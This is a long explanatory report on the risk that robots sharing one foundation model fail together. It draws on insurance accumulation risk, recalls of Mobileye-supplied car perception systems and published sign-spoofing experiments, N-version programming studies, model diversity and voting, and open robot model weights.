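Suppose x errors on the same day cost

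L(x) = x + x² / 100.

One error then costs about 1, while 100 errors on the same day cost 200 and 1,000 cost 11,000. The average daily cost is 1.02 if errors are independent, 1.22 with five separate models and 2.02 with one shared model. The table shows how much the shared model would have to improve to match the five separate models, depending on what the improvement affects.

| What improves | Necessary reduction | Resulting reduction in all errors |
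|---|---|---|
| All errors equally, through fewer ordinary errors and fewer trigger days | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary errors only | 87% | 78% |
| Number of trigger days only | 73% | 7% |
| Number of robots that err on each trigger day only | 50% | 5% |

A 40% lower error rate would be enough if the extra testing also made trigger days 40% rarer. But testing usually finds common problems more easily than rare ones. If it removed 40% of the ordinary errors and none of the trigger days, the shared model would cause fewer accidents in almost every year but still have a higher average cost than the separate models (1.65 against 1.22).

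The supplier could do as well by halving the number of robots that err on a trigger day, even though this would prevent only a twentieth of all errors. Quick reporting, a safe way to pause the robots and independent safety systems all help. A supplier of one shared model may be well placed to provide the first two, because it can see reports from every brand. But unlike Waymo, it doesn't own the robots, so it would need their makers to cooperate.

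These results depend on the loss function. If loss is proportional to the number of errors, the shared model doesn't need a lower error rate than the separate models. If loss is x² alone, its error rate has to be 78% lower. The calculation also assumes that the five separate models have no triggers in common. If all five misread the same glass jug, buying different models doesn't protect against that trigger, and a shared model with fewer errors is better.

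### How insurers treat accumulated losses

Insurers call it accumulation risk when one cause can lead to claims on many policies at once. They can usually make their losses more predictable by insuring more customers, because independent accidents average out. This stops working when errors are correlated. As N grows, the standard deviation of the number of errors, divided by its average, approaches

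√[ρ × (1 − p) / p].

In the example with one shared model, the typical deviation in the daily number of errors is at least about ten times the average, however many robots an insurer covers. If errors were independent, this ratio would shrink towards zero as the number of robots grew.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently control the accumulation risk from AI crudely, by excluding some shared causes, such as large outages at a model supplier, and by limiting payouts to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose each dangerous error in the example leads to a $100,000 claim and each supplier is covered for up to $50 million per event. A fault in one of five separate models would cost $20 million, which the policy would cover in full. A fault in the shared model would cost $100 million, leaving half unpaid. If the policy excluded faults in a supplier's model, it would pay nothing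 in either case.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers keep excluding accumulation risks that they can't yet insure, including failures of upstream models. They also suggest that contracts specify when several losses count as one event. For robots that share a model, that wording could determine whether a payout limit applies once to 1,000 accidents or separately to each. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Most of this exposure is to financial losses, but they expect it to spread quickly to property damage and injuries as AI agents move into vehicles and factories.

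Their analysis mainly concerns software agents built on large language models, and three suppliers account for over 80% of those deployments. They give several reasons why losses might be smaller than this concentration suggests: each supplier offers several kinds of model with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup from another supplier ready, and suppliers fix faults quickly. They also write that attacks that could affect every AI agent at once have so far appeared only in research demonstrations, and that none has caused a major loss. Robots benefit less from backups. A robot maker could switch to another general-purpose model for planning, but replacing a VLA model would require a second one already fine-tuned for the same body. A backup also helps only if someone notices the fault.

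The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that widespread reliance on a small number of models "creates single points of failure". It adds that developers and regulators struggle to test a model for all its uses in different sectors, and that fixing a model after release disrupts the businesses that depend on it. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a separate section on this risk and warned that a harmful system could quickly have a global and sometimes irreversible impact. Neither edition estimates how likely such a fault is.

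Insurers would need such estimates to set prices and reserves. Trout and colleagues call for modeling AI catastrophes to estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, as insurers already do for cyberattacks. For the shared model in the example, both figures would be about 1,000 errors in a day, or $100 million. A loss of that size could bankrupt a robot maker but would have little effect on the insurance industry, which Trout and colleagues expect to withstand catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars.

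A real calculation would also need the number of robots running on each foundation model, which is missing. Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks even the share of software agents that depends on the same three suppliers. Insurers could collect the figures for robots from the makers they cover.

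## What do shared suppliers of car perception systems show?

Car makers have bought perception systems from outside suppliers for more than two decades, and competing brands often buy from the same one. These systems use cameras and trained software to interpret the road for driver-assistance features, such as emergency braking and lane keeping. They are the nearest precedent for robots that share a foundation model, and far more of them are in use than such robots.

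The Israeli company Mobileye is one of the largest suppliers. According to its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*), its chips have gone into more than 230 million vehicles, and it works with over 50 car makers. It shipped about 35.7 million systems in 2025, up from 29 million in 2024. Manufacturers build roughly 90 million cars and vans a year, so Mobileye may supply around 40% of new ones. This is a crude estimate, because some cars need more than one chip and buyers keep some systems in stock.

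The figure of 230 million vehicles is a running total that covers about 1,400 vehicle models and several generations of chip and software, so the vehicles don't all share one perception model.

### What a car maker buys and what it can change

Mobileye's main product is the EyeQ, a chip with software that recognises things such as lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and speed limits. Mobileye mostly sells it to parts companies such as Magna, Valeo and ZF, which build it into equipment for car makers.

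From the fifth generation of the chip onwards, car makers can customise more of the system. A platform called DXP lets them choose how the car responds to traffic signals and when it gives way, with different settings for different countries, road types and weather. The sensing, perception and core driving policy stay the same, so two brands could brake differently and still misread the same sign. This is similar to a robot maker freezing a supplier's backbone and training only the parts closest to the action output.

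Many of these cars also share a map. More than 8 million vehicles send road data to Mobileye, which combines it into a map for driver-assistance systems. A wrong speed limit in the map could mislead cars of several brands on the same road. But if someone has tampered with a sign, a correct map gives the car something to check the sign against.

### Tape on a speed sign

In 2020 the security company McAfee reported an attack on Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system in two 2016 Teslas. Its researchers first designed stickers that made an ordinary webcam and a sign classifier misread a speed limit. The same kind of stickers fooled the Mobileye camera, which read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a single two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still misread the sign.

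When the driver double-tapped a lever, one version of Tesla's cruise control began to accelerate the car towards 85 mph, and the testers braked. Another brand with the same camera might only have shown the wrong number on its dashboard. McAfee tested only Teslas, so the experiment didn't show whether the tape worked on other brands.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to be susceptible, although the testing was very limited. The newer camera did not protect cars already on the road with the older system, and neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to fix that system. A supplier can therefore remove a weakness from its current product while many of its customers' machines still have that weakness for years.

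### Projected images

In the same year, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that two systems from different companies could share a weakness. When they briefly displayed flat images of objects and road signs to a Mobileye 630 unit and a Tesla Model X with Tesla's own system, both treated the images as real. A road sign hidden in an advertisement on a digital billboard could make the Tesla stop suddenly. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, an image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla and 0.125 seconds to fool the Mobileye unit.

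Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's technology by then, so a shared supplier probably doesn't explain the error. Both systems treated a flat image as a solid object, which suggests a common approach. The error would count as correlated, but switching from one system to the other would not have removed it.

### Attacks on newer cars

Both experiments are now dated, and few tests have been done on recent production cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the most useful one in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars of different brands, from model years 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They designed the stickers using two public vision models and drove each car past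 each altered sign three times.

Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 never worked and two worked every time. Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The same stickers did not affect the other car that could recognise stop signs, and the vulnerable car still recognised altered speed signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested whether attacks transfer between academic models.

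These results count against the idea that one sticker would fool every brand. They don't show how cars that share a supplier compare, because Wang, Xie and colleagues anonymized each brand's results and did not name the suppliers. They also tested the cars at only 5 mph, on sunny afternoons.

The success rate was low partly because of how the cars used the recognition model's output. Three of the four stored a sign after detecting it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it. They deleted it only when they passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent recognition the whole time the car could recognise the sign, whereas a false sign has to be recognised only once.

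Suppose a car has n chances to recognise a sign, and an attack works on each with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of hiding a real sign is qⁿ, and the probability of planting a false one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.5 and n is 5, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time but plants one 97% of the time. Memory of this kind would therefore make the brief phantom images more dangerous.

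A robot could work the same way. If it remembered that a jug was full after recognising it once, a few later misreadings would do no harm, but a false first reading of "empty" could persist. Two brands of robot with the same vision model could therefore fail on different scenes if only one had such a memory.

### Has one perception defect led to recalls at several brands?

No such case stands out in US records. Manufacturers must report vehicle recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. *Forward Collision Avoidance Recalls*, a third-party list based on NHTSA's data, contains 38 recalls up to April 2026, covering about 621,000 vehicles. Companies file separately even when they have bought the same faulty part, so separate filings are weak evidence against a shared fault. Many of the entries concern misaligned radars, overheating or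 other hardware faults. Kia and Mercedes-Benz both recalled vehicles on 19 July 2019 because automatic braking might not engage, but the list gives no cause for either recall.

The list is incomplete, and European records might contain a case, so this is a weak null result. Similar complaints at different companies are also inconclusive. NHTSA has separately investigated false automatic braking in Daimler trucks, two Honda models and the Volkswagen Atlas. NHTSA reports that the truck investigation covered 347 incidents, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* reports 475 incidents in a population of about 295,000 Hondas. A shared supplier could cause this pattern, but so could the difficulty of the task, since every automatic braking system has to balance missed obstacles against false alarms.

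A high crash-avoidance rating shows only that a car handles the scenes in the test. Mobileye notes that the Australian, Japanese and Korean rating programmes have fully aligned their policies with those of Euro NCAP, the European programme. Car makers and suppliers in many countries therefore aim for the same tests, which could hide errors that their cars share in other scenes, as happens with robot benchmarks. A useful comparison of brands would need results for individual scenes, along with each car's perception supplier and software version.

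### How long it takes to trace a camera fault

A recall at a single brand illustrates how slow tracing can be. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles, mostly Tucsons, because software in the front camera could make them brake too early. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) sets out the chronology:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Earliest of the reports that Hyundai later counted |
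| January 2025 | Hyundai opens an investigation after an owner's complaint |
| June 2025 | Its staff reproduce the early braking |
| July to October 2025 | Hyundai collects driving data from cars, and the camera's supplier, Mobis, analyses it |
| November 2025 | Joint track tests |
| February 2026 | Tests of new camera software |
| May 2026 | Hyundai decides on a recall |

By then it had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended the braking car. The investigation took 16 months, although Hyundai could collect data from its cars remotely and knew who had made the camera. The fault was also harder to identify than a broken part because it lay in how the system determined when to brake. If several brands had shared the software, each would have seen only some of the complaints.

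An official recall report can leave out the supplier whose model interprets the scene. This one names Mobis as the camera's manufacturer but doesn't identify who supplied the chip or the vision software inside it. Mobis is a Mobileye customer, but this camera may not have contained Mobileye technology.

### Supplier defects that did spread across brands

Shared parts other than perception systems have repeatedly caused recalls at several brands. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, a fault in a Bendix brake-control unit led to recalls in late 2024 of nearly 500,000 trucks from Volvo, Mack, International and Paccar, which makes Kenworths and Peterbilts. Electrical noise could make the unit process commands incorrectly or stop working. This could affect antilock braking, stability control and active cruise control (Lockridge, 2024).

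Part numbers helped the truck makers find the affected vehicles. Paccar, for example, identified its trucks by the part numbers Bendix had provided, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V915*. Suppliers can also report a defect themselves. NHTSA's *Blank or Inverted Rearview Camera Image* (2025) records that the parts company Magna notified the agency in September 2025 of a recall over blank or inverted rear-view images. These images are shown to the driver, so the fault did not involve software misjudging a scene.

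Even cars of the same model may run different software. A Toyota and Lexus recall in October 2025 covered only vehicles whose parking-assist computer had particular software from one supplier, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744* (2025). A count by brand or model would have included cars without the defect.

Airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata are the best-known example of a shared defect. Some burst in crashes and threw metal fragments at the people inside. One ruptured in a Honda in 2004, and Honda began a small recall in 2008. Several other brands issued recalls in 2013, but investigators did not agree until 2016 that the main cause was the deterioration of the propellant, ammonium nitrate, after long exposure to heat and humidity. The US recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

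A flaw can take years to diagnose even when the faulty parts come from one supplier, as happened with Takata's airbag inflators. The inflators aged at different rates in different climates, and early recalls were attributed to particular production errors. A flaw in a robot model can also stay hidden for years if its trigger is rare.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Driver assistance has narrow functions, so engineers can list the signs, lanes and obstacles a car must recognise, and they can test each one on a track. A general-purpose robot may have to interpret almost any object and instruction, so its supplier can test only a smaller fraction of what it will encounter.

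A driver usually supervises the car as well. If a camera reads a 35 speed limit sign as 85, most drivers will ignore the error, and nobody will file a report. Supervision prevents accidents but also keeps shared errors out of the recall records, which makes the absence of a multi-brand perception recall less reassuring. Drivers can't prevent every accident. In the Hyundai case, the car braked without warning, and the danger came from the vehicle behind.

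Car recalls also rely on a mature system. From 2021 to 2025, manufacturers had a final repair available within 60 days in 79% of US vehicle recalls, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026). These recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles because larger recalls tended to take longer. Recalls with a repair within 60 days averaged about 22,000 vehicles, and those that took six months to a year averaged about 118,000. The repair for a defect shared by many brands would probably also take a long time.

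If robot makers can update their machines remotely, as Waymo did after its Phoenix collisions, they could fix software faults faster. But they would first have to know which machines have the fault. A brake-control unit keeps its part number when a truck maker installs it, but robot makers can trace a fine-tuned copy of downloaded weights only if they record where it came from.

Fine-tuning, however, might lead robots from different brands to share fewer errors than cars with the same camera software do. Many robot makers retrain part or all of a supplier's model, while Mobileye's customers leave its perception software unchanged.

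### From cars to humanoids

On 3 February 2026, Mobileye completed its purchase of Mentee Robotics, which develops humanoid robots. It plans to combine Mentee's platform with its own AI and production expertise. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Mobileye (2026) named humanoid robotics as a future source of revenue, though driver assistance provided almost all of its revenue in 2025. It has not said that Mentee's robots will run the perception software it supplies for cars. If they do, a weakness that researchers find in a car camera will be worth testing on a humanoid too.

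## Can using several different models stop robots failing together?

Software engineers have long tried to guard against design errors by using several different programs for the same job. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all N versions on every input and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

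### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

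Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already corrected.

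According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), groups of three versions that voted by majority were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, though some single versions were more reliable than some of the groups.

### Why separately built versions fail together

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why independence was unlikely. Imagine every program that teams might write from a given specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

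P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Robots A and B in the glare example had unrelated models, and the formula accounts for their shared failures. The square of their average failure rate is 0.0196 and the variance is 0.0324. These add up to 0.052, or 52 shared failures per 1,000 scenes.

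Assuming independence can cause a much larger error when failures are rare. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 1 input in about 170. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 1 input in 30,000, but they both fail on 1 in 270 because a few inputs are very hard.

Majority voting can make failures more likely on hard inputs. If three versions each fail independently on an input with probability θ, the majority is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. Voting therefore cuts a 10% failure rate to 2.8% but raises a 70% failure rate to 78%. If three robot models each usually mistake a glass door for an open doorway, a robot that follows their majority vote would make that mistake more often than a robot using just one of them.

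Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found a way out, at least in theory. If teams use two different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independent methods would. Suppose a robot with a different sensor fails on 5% of glare scenes and about 16% of clear ones. It fails on 14% of scenes overall, like robot A, but the two fail together on only about 12 scenes in 1,000, compared with 20 if their failures were independent.

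A different method can be a poor choice if it is much less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two versions built with one good method may outperform a pair built with different methods, and that mixing methods can worsen majority voting among three versions.

### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Hiring separate teams is expensive, which is one reason N-version programming remained rare. AI can now write many versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification and 48 programs from five AI coding systems, in three programming languages. In a million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

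Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using different coding systems reduced the overlap in failures only modestly. Among pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 55% failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

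Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But one program caused more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. Voting could not remove the common mistake. The worst groups failed 419 times, a typical number when two of the three programs have the same fault.

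Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. On average, a single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time. Voting among five raised this to 91%. They compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

| How the three voting programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain achieved |
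|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

The choice of models mattered most. Groups of three programs drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least correlated pair, achieved 59% of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 69%. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs made results worse. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which passed 98% of the time alone, compared with 97% for the best pair.

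These percentages probably understate how different the models' faults were, because the baseline treats all tests of the same program as equally hard. When Nogueira and colleagues looked separately at extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size, failures coincided even more. This is discouraging for robots, because a second model would be most useful in unusual scenes.

### How far can one dataset go?

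Training several models on the same data is cheaper than collecting new data for each. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this can stop all the models from failing on the same input. The analysis covers models that give yes-or-no answers.

Some errors come from chance in training, and others come from the data. If only some training runs produce a model that misreads a scene, retraining with different random numbers will often produce one that reads it correctly. But if the data lacks the necessary examples, retraining on the same data won't help.

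Suppose glass doors appear in 1 of every 10,000 recordings. A random dataset of 10,000 recordings has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on it may then fail at glass doors. With 50,000 recordings, the chance is 0.7%. More generally, Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the probability of a joint failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ), however many models one trains.

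Training each model on separate data can make the models less likely to fail together. If each model learns from its own independent sample and misjudges a particular scene with probability q, then t models all misjudge it with probability qᵗ. Each sample must still be large enough to train a good model. Robot recordings are also less independent than this formula requires, since two halves of a dataset from one laboratory will share the same tables, cameras and operator habits.

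### Different models across a market

If robot makers choose different suppliers, nobody combines the models' answers, so diversity doesn't correct any individual robot's mistake. It can only reduce the number of robots that make the mistake together.

Suppose one model fails on 1% of scenes and another on 3%, and all copies of a model fail on the same scenes. If every robot runs the better model, all of them fail on 1% of scenes. If half switch to the other model and the two fail independently, all the robots fail on only 0.03% of scenes. But half of them fail on another 3.9% of scenes, and the average failure rate across the robots doubles to 2%. If instead a third of the better model's failures happen on scenes where the other model also fails, all the robots fail on 0.33% of scenes.

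When one model is clearly the best, using several therefore means running some robots on a worse one. A hospital that must keep some robots running might accept more frequent small failures to reduce the chance that all its robots fail at once. For a household with one robot, the best model is the obvious choice. Over time, suppliers may also copy each other's datasets and methods, so a diverse market can become less diverse even if the number of suppliers stays the same.

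### Why robots can't simply vote on movements

Having two models on one robot check each other would catch some errors before they cause harm. Knight and Leveson's programs were easy to compare because each input had one correct answer, but a robot often has several good ways to move, so two models' outputs can differ without either being wrong.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a robot that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. Half of its 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and a policy that averaged the two pushed the block into the obstacle. Averaging the outputs of a model that goes left and one that goes right would have the same result.

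This error also occurs within single models. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a proof that a policy whose output changes smoothly with its starting noise can't cover two separate safe movements without giving some probability to the unsafe ones between them. *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) reports real-robot tests in which averaging between routes around an obstacle caused 7% of one model's trials to fail, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the models the paper proposes.

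Two models with the same design and training data may disagree even when both are right. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies to turn a T-shaped object 180 degrees, using equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise demonstrations. Each policy almost always turned it in one direction, but the direction varied between policies. If two models each settle on a direction at random, a program that compares their movements will report a disagreement half the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

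### Combining and checking robot models

Instead of averaging every proposal, a robot can group similar ones and discard the rest. *VOTE* (2025) describes a program that compares a VLA model's latest action with its earlier predictions for the same moment, and averages only the larger group. This can remove an erratic movement. But all the votes come from one model, so if it consistently mistakes a full jug for an empty one, all the votes will share that mistake.

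In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine two different policies that each produce movements by refining noise. At each step, their program mixes the changes the two policies would make to the movement. They proved that some mixture has an error no larger than the better policy's, and in simulated and real tests the combination could outperform both.

Mixing policies helps less when their errors are more similar. If two policies have equally large errors with correlation r, an equal mixture has a mean squared error (1 + r) / 2 times that of either one. Independent errors halve it, a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by a quarter, and identical errors leave it unchanged. Mixing also doesn't fully solve the obstacle problem, because if one policy only ever goes left and the other only right, the mixture may still point between them. Cao and colleagues choose the best weights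 by trying eleven mixtures on each task, which works for a known task but not for a scene that nobody has tested.

*SWAP* uses a program that chooses one policy at each step instead of blending several. But choosing the policy most likely to succeed is not a safety check.

A safety check could compare the models' interpretations instead of their movements. Before a robot picks up a jug, two models could each judge whether it is full. After the movement, the second model could check whether the first completed the task. The second model would need to know what should happen, but not how to move the arm.

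Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests a way to measure how independent a checker is from the model it checks. The method is meant for software security but would also work for robots. It takes the fraction of the first model's own errors that the checker misses and divides it by the fraction of errors planted independently by engineers that the checker misses. If the checker misses 40% of the robot's own errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and tests with planted errors alone would greatly overstate the protection.

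### The cost of a second model

Computing time need not be the main obstacle to using several models. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), each of the two stages of a typical VLA model takes a few milliseconds on a high-end graphics chip, and one run produces 10 to 50 actions. At 50 actions a second, the robot may move for up to a second before it needs the next set of actions.

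A robot's own computer is usually slower and needs enough memory for both models. A model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Running both models in the cloud would save memory on the robot but make it depend on its network connection.

Preparing and maintaining the second model may cost more than running it. If it also controls movement, the maker has to fine-tune it for the same robot body. Each update to either model can change how often they disagree, so the maker has to test the pair again. Training both models on the same demonstrations saves money, but they may then learn the same shortcut.

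### What should a robot do when its models disagree?

When two models disagree, neither has a majority. Knight and Leveson described how existing systems handled this. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land with backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red.

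Many robots can stop safely. A fixed arm can hold its position, and a slow cart can brake. But a humanoid that freezes halfway through a step may fall, and one that stops while carrying hot water may block someone's way out. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes there is no safe state to fall back on, so even a detected failure counts as a failure.

Stopping also has to be fairly safe because many stops will be unnecessary. Suppose the acting model and the checker each fail on 1,000 of 100,000 scenes, and they fail together on 500 of them. The checker catches the acting model's other 500 errors, but it also stops the robot in 500 scenes where only the checker is wrong, so half of the stops are unnecessary.

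This ratio is the same at any correlation if the two models fail equally often. The check reduces harm only if a stop is less than half as likely to cause harm as an uncorrected error. If the models also disagree about equally good movements, stopping has to be even safer. Correlation determines how many errors the check can catch, from almost all when failures are independent to none when they always coincide.

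A robot that can't stop safely when its two models disagree needs another response, such as setting down what it is holding, lowering its body or moving to a clear area. A simple controller that doesn't rely on either model would have to do this, because the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. A third model could break the tie, but if it has the same blind spot as the model that is wrong, the two will outvote the correct one.

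### Mobileye's separate sensing systems

Mobileye has designed two perception systems for driverless cars. One uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds its own picture of the surroundings. Mobileye calls this "True Redundancy". Many other designs merge the data from all sensors first, so a fault in the merging software can corrupt the whole picture.

Mobileye argues that testing the two systems separately takes far less driving than testing the combination. By Littlewood and colleagues' calculation, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure. If two such systems fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing the combination would take about 460 million hours.

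The saving depends on the systems failing independently. If 1% of each system's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because engineers could not test for long enough to rule out such rare shared failures.

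Different sensors are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, because glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that this argument applies only to physical failures. The software behind both sensors can still have similar design faults, for instance if both development teams overlook the same kind of obstacle. Radar and lidar also can't tell whether a traffic light is red, so a second system that relies on them provides little or no check on that decision.

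Robots can use the same principle more cheaply, as in the defence that compares joint readings with the camera image.

### Which differences count most?

No published experiment appears to have varied robots' sensors, data, training methods and suppliers one at a time. Any ranking of how well each kind of variation prevents robots from failing together is therefore a judgement based on theory and results from other kinds of software.

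A different type of sensor probably helps most when it measures the property that matters, such as weight or distance. It then gives the robot information that no camera-based model has, however well trained.

The next thing to vary is the training data. Cohen and colleagues showed that retraining can't make up for examples missing from the data, and robot models from different lineages have failed in similar ways after learning from the same demonstrations. The datasets have to differ in their coverage of the scenes that cause failures, since two large datasets may both lack glass doors, for example.

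Using models with different lineages and training methods should also help. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 27% for groups from one model. But their models differed in data, size and training, so the experiment can't show which difference led to the larger gain.

The supplier's name is the weakest guide to whether two models will fail together. Ghanem notes that models from different suppliers usually still have overlapping training data. Two models from the same supplier that were trained on different recordings and use different sensors could check each other better than models from two suppliers that a robot maker has fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The maker can test a pair by running both models on the same difficult scenes and counting how often they fail together.

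## Do openly released model weights raise or lower the risk?

A robot maker can test two models on the same difficult scenes only if it can run both. If a model's weights are openly released, anyone can download, inspect and retrain it. But free weights also encourage many makers to start from the same base model, so their robots can inherit the same faults.

### What is openly available

The best-known open robot models in December 2026 include NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, and Hugging Face's SmolVLA. Physical Intelligence released π0 so that anyone could fine-tune it for their own robots and tasks. Chinese companies have released open models too, such as DeepCybo's PhysBrain 1.5, which has 8 billion weights (Le Fil Robotique, *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks*, September 2026).

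Hugging Face shows how often people downloaded a model in the past month and how many fine-tuned versions of it they have published. The counts below come from four pages: *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* and *smolvla base* from LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library; NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5 3B*; and andrewc76's *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, a derivative of GR00T N1.7.

| Model | Date of count | Downloads in a month | Published fine-tuned versions |
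|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | September 2025 | 25,344 | 631 |
| π0.5 | August 2026 | 21,342 | 328 |
| GR00T N1.7 | July 2026 | No figure | 83 |
| GR00T N1.5 | May 2026 | 3,704 | 41 |

These figures don't count robots. One developer can download a model many times, and a company that fine-tunes a model privately doesn't appear in the last column. Some published versions have hardly any users. For example, *SmolVLA HSR V1* by ashley77, trained on data from a robotics competition, had three downloads in a month.

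### Which licence applies?

It is unclear which licence covers GR00T N1.7. In a copy of its repository's introduction, NVIDIA calls the model "fully commercially licensable under Apache 2.0", a standard open-source licence. But hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0* that the model card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement instead. NVIDIA also applies its own agreement to *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a fine-tuned version it published in July. Perhaps Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's agreement covers the weights. Both licences allow commercial use.

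Licensing is also unclear for other models. LeRobot's *pi052 base* places π0.5 under Google's Gemma licence because the model derives from PaliGemma, but Qualcomm's *Pi0.5* lists Apache 2.0. The user hongjianfan, in *Open source License info*, could not find a licence on SmolVLA's model card.

Licences affect how many commercial robots can share a foundation model. According to OpenRAL's *rskill gr00t n17 libero*, GR00T N1, N1.5 and N1.6 had a noncommercial licence. NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* announcement presented N1.7 as the version that allowed commercial use. A company without a separate agreement with NVIDIA therefore could not sell robots with open GR00T weights until April 2026.

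### Compressed versions

Developers compress models to fit on a robot's own computer. On 4 December 2026, Multiverse Computing announced Ash, two compressed versions of π0.5. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) says they are about 60% smaller than the original. Both ran on a small NVIDIA computer where the original, at full precision, ran out of memory. The weights are on Hugging Face, according to らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026), a Japanese news report.

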